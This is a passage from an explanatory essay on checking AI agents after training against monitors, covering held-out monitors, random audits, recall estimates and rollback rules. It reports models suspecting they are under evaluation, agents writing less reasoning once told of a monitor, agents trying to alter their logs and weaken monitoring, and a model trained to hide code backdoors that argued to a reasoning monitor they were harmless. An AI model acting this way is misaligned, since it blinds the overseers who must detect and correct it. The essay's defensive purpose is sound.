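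A sandbox test of the unsafe tendency may make a policy look safer than it is, because the policy may suspect a test and behave differently. AISI found that 96% of the time in one set of runs, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. These results don't show that either model behaved differently, but OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. An audit of ordinary work is less exposed to this problem, because the policy acts before anyone chooses which actions to review.

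The same findings are partly reassuring. OpenAI's agents had tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning about these attempts remained easy to read, and METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that they had succeeded in tampering with that reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

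### An order for the checks

The developer has to set monitors aside before training begins, because a monitor is no longer held out once the policy has been trained on its verdicts. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends collecting several detectors whose errors have little in common, training on some and keeping the rest for evaluation. But using diverse monitors also makes training more effective. The essay describes an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. The model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors when a monitor checked only its output, and argued that the backdoors were harmless when a monitor checked its reasoning. When it faced both monitors, it could not use its reasoning to get more backdoors through without alerting the reasoning monitor. A developer with only two good monitors therefore has to choose between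 stronger training and a reliable check afterwards. For overrides, the check usually matters more, because screening or repairing the task can reduce the unsafe behaviour without training on a second monitor.

The random audit should also start before training, with the same reviewers and the same kinds of task. In the coding example, 2,000 unflagged actions would include about five unsafe ones that the monitor missed before training. A count of 18 after training would suggest a change in the policy or the monitor. The developer can rule out a change in the reviewers by comparing how many planted actions they caught in each audit.

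Comparing the monitor with a held-out detector gives a second estimate of the monitor's recall. The estimate is the share of the unsafe actions found by the detector that the monitor also flagged. Suppose the detector catches 60% of unsafe actions, its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, and people have checked all its flags. If the monitor's recall is still 80%, the detector will find 7.5 unsafe actions on average, and the monitor will have flagged six of them, or 80%. If recall has fallen to 10%, the detector will find 60, and the monitor will again have flagged six, or 10%. But if the detector shares the monitor's blind spot and finds only those six, the estimate will be 100%, so agreement between two similar detectors is weak evidence of high recall. The developer should also run both on stored unsafe actions with checked labels to see whether either has changed.

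The developer should write down a rollback rule before seeing these results, and keep a copy of the policy from before the retraining. For the coding agent, the rule could be to restore the old version if the audit of 2,000 actions finds three or more harmful ones that the monitor missed. This rule would reject a policy on which the monitor still had 80% recall only 1.4% of the time, and it would almost never accept one on which recall had fallen to 10%. At 29% recall, where as much harm gets through as before the retraining, it would reject the policy about seven times in eight. A developer who wanted more certainty would need a larger sample.

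After a rollback, the developer's next step depends on what the checks found. If the agent had found a new way to cheat on its tasks, the developer can repair the task or switch from penalties to screening and train again. If the agent was deliberately working against its overseers, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that the developer should probably not deploy it. The developer should count every new attempt as another candidate and report the failures along with the final result. Once the developer has used a held-out monitor's verdicts to guide a few rounds of changes, that monitor is no longer really held out, so the final decision needs one that the developer has not yet consulted.
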